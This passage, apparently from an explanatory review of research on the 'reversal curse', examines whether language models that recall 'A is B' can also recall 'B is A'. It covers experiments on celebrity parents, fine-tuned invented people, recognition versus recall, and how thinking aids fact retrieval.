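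This would be easy to test by asking two separate groups of people one question each. A person who heard both questions could use the first to answer the second, much as a model can use a fact in context. One of the researchers offered to include any results in later versions of the paper, and a participant hoped to run the test on a small scale, but the final version contains no such experiment.

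Berglund and colleagues cite research on memory for sequences, in which people find backward recall harder than forward recall. In a 1995 study by Li and Lewandowsky, changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms. Work by van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023) indicates that other primates often fail to reverse what they have learned in one temporal order. It is unclear how far these findings apply to questions about parents and children, since reciting a list backwards means reordering a whole series and a parent and child are only two items.

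Alice Wanderland, another participant in the discussion, compared the curse to people's inability to hear a tune backwards, and wrote that children under about seven do not automatically infer "B is A" from "A is B". But the celebrity-parent test measures recall of facts learned long before, which is different from drawing an inference from a statement.

If tests clearly showed the same gap in people, it would be harder to treat the gap as a defect peculiar to language models, but models might still store facts in only one direction.

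### Mayne's fine-tuning experiment

Andrew Mayne (2023), in *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, challenged the fine-tuning experiments rather than the questions about real parents. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted each training text as a prompt and a completion, and Berglund and colleagues had split their sentences between the two. Mayne left the prompt empty, put the whole sentence in the completion, and trained GPT-3.5 on text that falsely credited Tom Cruise with writing a book. He reported better results, and forum participants took the post to claim that a model can sometimes learn the reverse direction.

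One of the researchers replied that they had already trained on both the prompt and the completion, so it is unclear why moving the sentence should matter. The researcher also said that Mayne had used only one name. Training on many sentences about Tom Cruise may make a model more likely to write "Tom Cruise" whatever the question.

Ruling this out would require comparing two probabilities after training. Let *T* be the name "Tom Cruise", *d* the description of the invented book, and *d*′ a description of an unrelated book. If the model has learned to get from the book to its supposed author, P(*T* | *d*) should be clearly higher than P(*T* | *d*′). If it has only become more likely to produce the name whatever the prompt, the two should be about equal. The comparison with random names in the experiment on invented people was a similar check.

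According to one participant's reading of Mayne's post, the method worked for Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne, one of the invented people. This would be expected if the result depended on a name the model already produced easily, but a single famous name is too little evidence to decide the matter.

### Why the Cruise question is no longer a fair test

Sentences that name Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son were probably rare when the researchers ran the test, but the paper included one, and outlets such as The Decoder then discussed the same family. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, says that a model whose training text extends past about September 2023 can probably answer the question for this reason.

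A newer model that answers correctly may have read about the reversal curse and learned the fact in the order of the question, so its success is not evidence that it can reverse facts. A failure would still be informative.

Instructions in the forum discussion recommend testing with less famous celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. The tester first checks that the model can name the parent, then asks for the child in a separate conversation that never mentions the child's name. These pairs are public, so they could also end up in training text. But the accompanying list puts each celebrity before the parent, so a model trained on it would mostly see the forward order again.

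## The view that the reverse fact is stored but hard to recall

People can recognize names they can't produce. If language models can too, GPT-4 may have stored a link from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise but failed to produce his name when given hers. Researchers have investigated this possibility by comparing recall, where a model has to produce the answer, with recognition, where it only has to confirm or pick out an answer it is shown.

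### Asking GPT-4 to confirm its own answers

Gandhi reran the celebrity-parent test and found the same gap, then asked yes/no questions containing both names, in both directions, such as "Is Craig Hemsworth Chris Hemsworth's father?" and "Is Chris Hemsworth Craig Hemsworth's child?" Gandhi asked the model each question five times. The gap largely disappeared. GPT-4 did about equally well in the two directions, and GPT-3.5 did better on the question about the child.

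However, GPT-4 confirmed only 59% of the parents it had named, and its wrong answers often included the right fact. In one answer, it denied that Michael Gadot was the father of the actor Gal Gadot and then wrote that her father was Michael Gadot. Gandhi trained a small classifier to detect such contradictions and found them in about 40% to 50% of the wrong answers. That share is approximate because the classifier was right on only 90% of the responses held back to check it.

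Gandhi takes the contradictions as further evidence of the reversal curse. But they also appeared when the question followed the forward order, so direction alone can't explain them. The answer format may have contributed, since GPT-4 had to write "Yes" or "No" before the supporting fact. Gandhi suggests shared names as another possible cause. GPT-4 denied that Robert Johnson was the father of the actor Aaron Taylor-Johnson, then wrote that the father was a different Robert Johnson from the famous musician.

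The 59% score is hard to interpret because the expected answer was always "Yes". A model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%, and an overcautious model would have scored low regardless of what it knew. A better test would include false parent-child pairs. Some of GPT-4's rejections may also have been correct, because the parent was a name it had invented earlier.

### Encoded facts and known facts

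*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion, compares recall with recognition on a much larger scale. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A forward question gives whichever name comes first in the article and asks for the second, and a reverse question gives the second and asks for the first. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the bassist Bobby Paterson as a founder. The forward question asks which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again. The reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with them.

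The researchers collected eight answers to each question and had another model grade them. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*).

They used this grade to define two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the article's text up to the second name. One task is to continue the text, and the other is to answer a question about what comes next.
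- A model *knows* a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the article, two wordings in each direction.

They measured knowledge both with and without thinking, the text a model generates to work through a question before it answers. They always measured encoding without it.

GPT-5 encoded about 95% of the facts. Without thinking, it recalled 82.9% of those facts when asked in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. But when the researchers offered four options, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Blind guessing cannot explain the multiple-choice results, because a guesser would get more than half of the eight answers right on both wordings less than 0.1% of the time.

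Thinking nearly closed GPT-5's gap. It added about 12 points in the forward direction and 19 in reverse:

| GPT-5, share of encoded facts recalled | Forward | Reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| Including facts recalled only with thinking | About 95% | About 93% | 2 points |

The encoding tasks have the same answer as the forward question, so counting only encoded facts could favour the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts and found the same pattern. Wording also made little difference, as none of their 104 comparisons between a formal and a natural phrasing was statistically significant.

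The results on rare facts also bear on obscure parents. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. A model may therefore store a fact about an obscure subject and still fail to produce it, apart from any effect of the question's direction.

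These are general facts, not celebrity-parent pairs, and a 9-point gap is far smaller than GPT-4's 46-point gap (79% versus 33%). The reverse questions were also unusually specific. When a question had several possible answers, the researchers added a clue or dropped the fact. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so they included the director's name. The question "Name a child of [parent]" has no added clue.

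"Reverse" here means the opposite of the order in one Wikipedia article. Other pages may mention Paterson before Love and Money, in which case the reversal curse would not apply.

### Checking each option in the forward direction

Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no reverse link should struggle with reverse questions in any format. Since models can pick out correct answers that they cannot produce, they conclude that the link is stored in both directions and only recall fails. Their encoding tasks test only the forward direction, so the tasks do not establish this. The conclusion depends on how models choose the right option.

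Suppose a model has stored the fact that the actor Elliot Page's mother is Martha Philpotts, but nothing under her name. If someone asks it to name a child of Martha Philpotts, it has nothing to look up. If the question offers Page and three other actors as options, the model can look up each actor's mother and find the match. Gandhi's yes/no questions also supplied the celebrity's name, so the model can succeed in either format with the forward fact alone.

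This could explain why reverse questions were sometimes easier in multiple choice. A reverse question gives the model four actors' names to start from instead of the one in a forward question. If it can't recall Page's mother, it may still rule out the other three actors because it knows their mothers.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, provide evidence that some models do work this way. They fine-tuned several chat models on the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, then gave each model a description and asked for the name. The results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters were typical:

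| Order in training | Producing the name | Picking the name from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The scores for producing the name measure how much of the right answer appears in the response. For picking it, chance is 25%.

When the training facts put the name first, the model could recognize names it could not produce, as Calderon and colleagues would expect. But on facts that put the description first, it could produce the name yet did little better than chance at picking it from a list. A link that worked in both directions would have let it recognize the name in either case. A forward check explains both results. The model starts from each name in the options and tries to recall what it learned about that name, which works only if training put the name first.

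Lin and colleagues found further signs of this when they asked four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing a name. The fact began with a name 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the training order. One model had learned that the composer of an underwater symphony was Uriah Hawthorne. When it had to choose among four names, including Hawthorne's, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton.

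Lin and colleagues still interpret success on multiple-choice questions as a sign that models understand that A and B are equivalent but are poor at backward recall. A forward check could also explain that success. The results don't rule out reverse links in GPT-5, which is much stronger than the models Lin and colleagues tested and learned its facts in pretraining. Even if GPT-5 has such links, it may store each direction separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded about smaller models that had learned to reverse facts.

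### How thinking could find the answer

A thinking model can supply its own options, as GPT-4 did when a forum commenter prompted it to list celebrities and their mothers. In a search of this kind for Martha Philpotts's child, let *c* be the chance that the model lists Page, and *v* the chance that it then recalls his mother correctly. Leaving aside false matches, its chance of success is

*c* × *v*.

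In multiple choice, *c* is 1. If the model instead listed 50 celebrities at random from the 1,000 in the original test, and *v* were 79%, it would succeed about 4% of the time. Listing 500 would raise that to about 40%. In practice, a model would probably start with the most famous actors, so the method should work better for Tom Cruise's mother than for the mother of a minor actor.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, observed a model doing this. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented people, then trained it to think about such questions by showing it examples and rewarding correct answers. They tested it on 30 people whose names had always come before their descriptions. The model failed without thinking, even with 16 attempts, but did much better than chance when it thought first. Its accuracy on a single attempt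 was low, though, and well below its accuracy when the facts were in its context.

In one successful case, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It went through more than 20 invented people, recalling what each was known for and rejecting them one by one, until it reached Dominic Mullins and recalled that he was the diver. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that the model found the answer by recalling forward facts, and that thinking had not enabled it to reverse the fact directly.

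This shows what thinking can do, but not what GPT-5 does by default. The training examples taught the model to guess and check, and extra practice producing names from the dataset made the right candidates easier to generate. The model also had only 120 names to search. A model asked about a real parent has far more candidates, though it may have clues such as a surname.

### Easier recall or inference

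Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might make a stored fact easier to recall, the explanation they prefer.

Models trained to use thinking were more consistent when they did, getting a larger share of the eight answers correct, which the researchers cite as evidence against luck. Those models also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out inference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer easier recall as the explanation partly because it is simpler, since a model that has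 already stored the answer does not need to derive it from other facts.

This reasoning does not rule out listing and checking. That method uses the target fact in the forward direction, and the encoding tasks measure whether the model has stored it in that direction. The method would therefore also work mainly on encoded facts. It could make answers more consistent too, because a model that finds and confirms the right candidate will usually give that answer.

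*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that thinking can ease recall without such a search. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no candidates or facts, yet accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with filler. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens let the model do more internal computation. Filler never helped as much as real thinking, and very long filler was less helpful.

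The content of the thinking also mattered. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without thinking but correctly after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with thinking switched off when the researchers gave it the facts from that list, except the one that identified the tenth king. Across their questions, such facts helped more than filler of similar length. The benefit shrank but did not disappear when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the right answer. Related facts can therefore help a model recall an answer they don't mention.

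Gekhman and colleagues did not compare forward and reverse questions, so their results do not explain why GPT-5's gap shrank. Repeating the filler experiment on reverse questions would test whether filler alone narrows the gap. If it did, the model would not need to write out a list of candidates to narrow it.

They also found that false facts in a model's thinking can lead it to a wrong answer. On the same set of questions, answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions account for some of this difference, but a smaller effect remained when they compared answers to the same question. For example, a model looking for Martha Philpotts's child could misremember her as another actor's mother and name that actor.

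Even when a model fails to recall a fact with thinking switched on, the fact may still be stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026) report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that reasoning models do not by default think in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that further training can improve this.

### The original pairs and newer models

No one appears to have published results from asking a model released in 2025 or 2026 both questions about the original pairs. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) still cites GPT-4's 79% and 33%, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses GPT-4's failure on the Cruise question as its example. Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested some of these pairs on fine-tuned models, so their results do not show what the models knew before fine-tuning.

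GPT-5's results on Wikipedia facts are the closest substitute, and companies have released stronger models since. A rerun on current models would need to exclude the widely discussed Cruise question, compare answers with and without thinking, and examine the thinking text where developers make it available. A model that names Elliot Page after listing actors and their mothers may have used only forward facts. Naming him immediately, with no answer options and no thinking, would be better evidence of a stored link from Martha Philpotts to her son.
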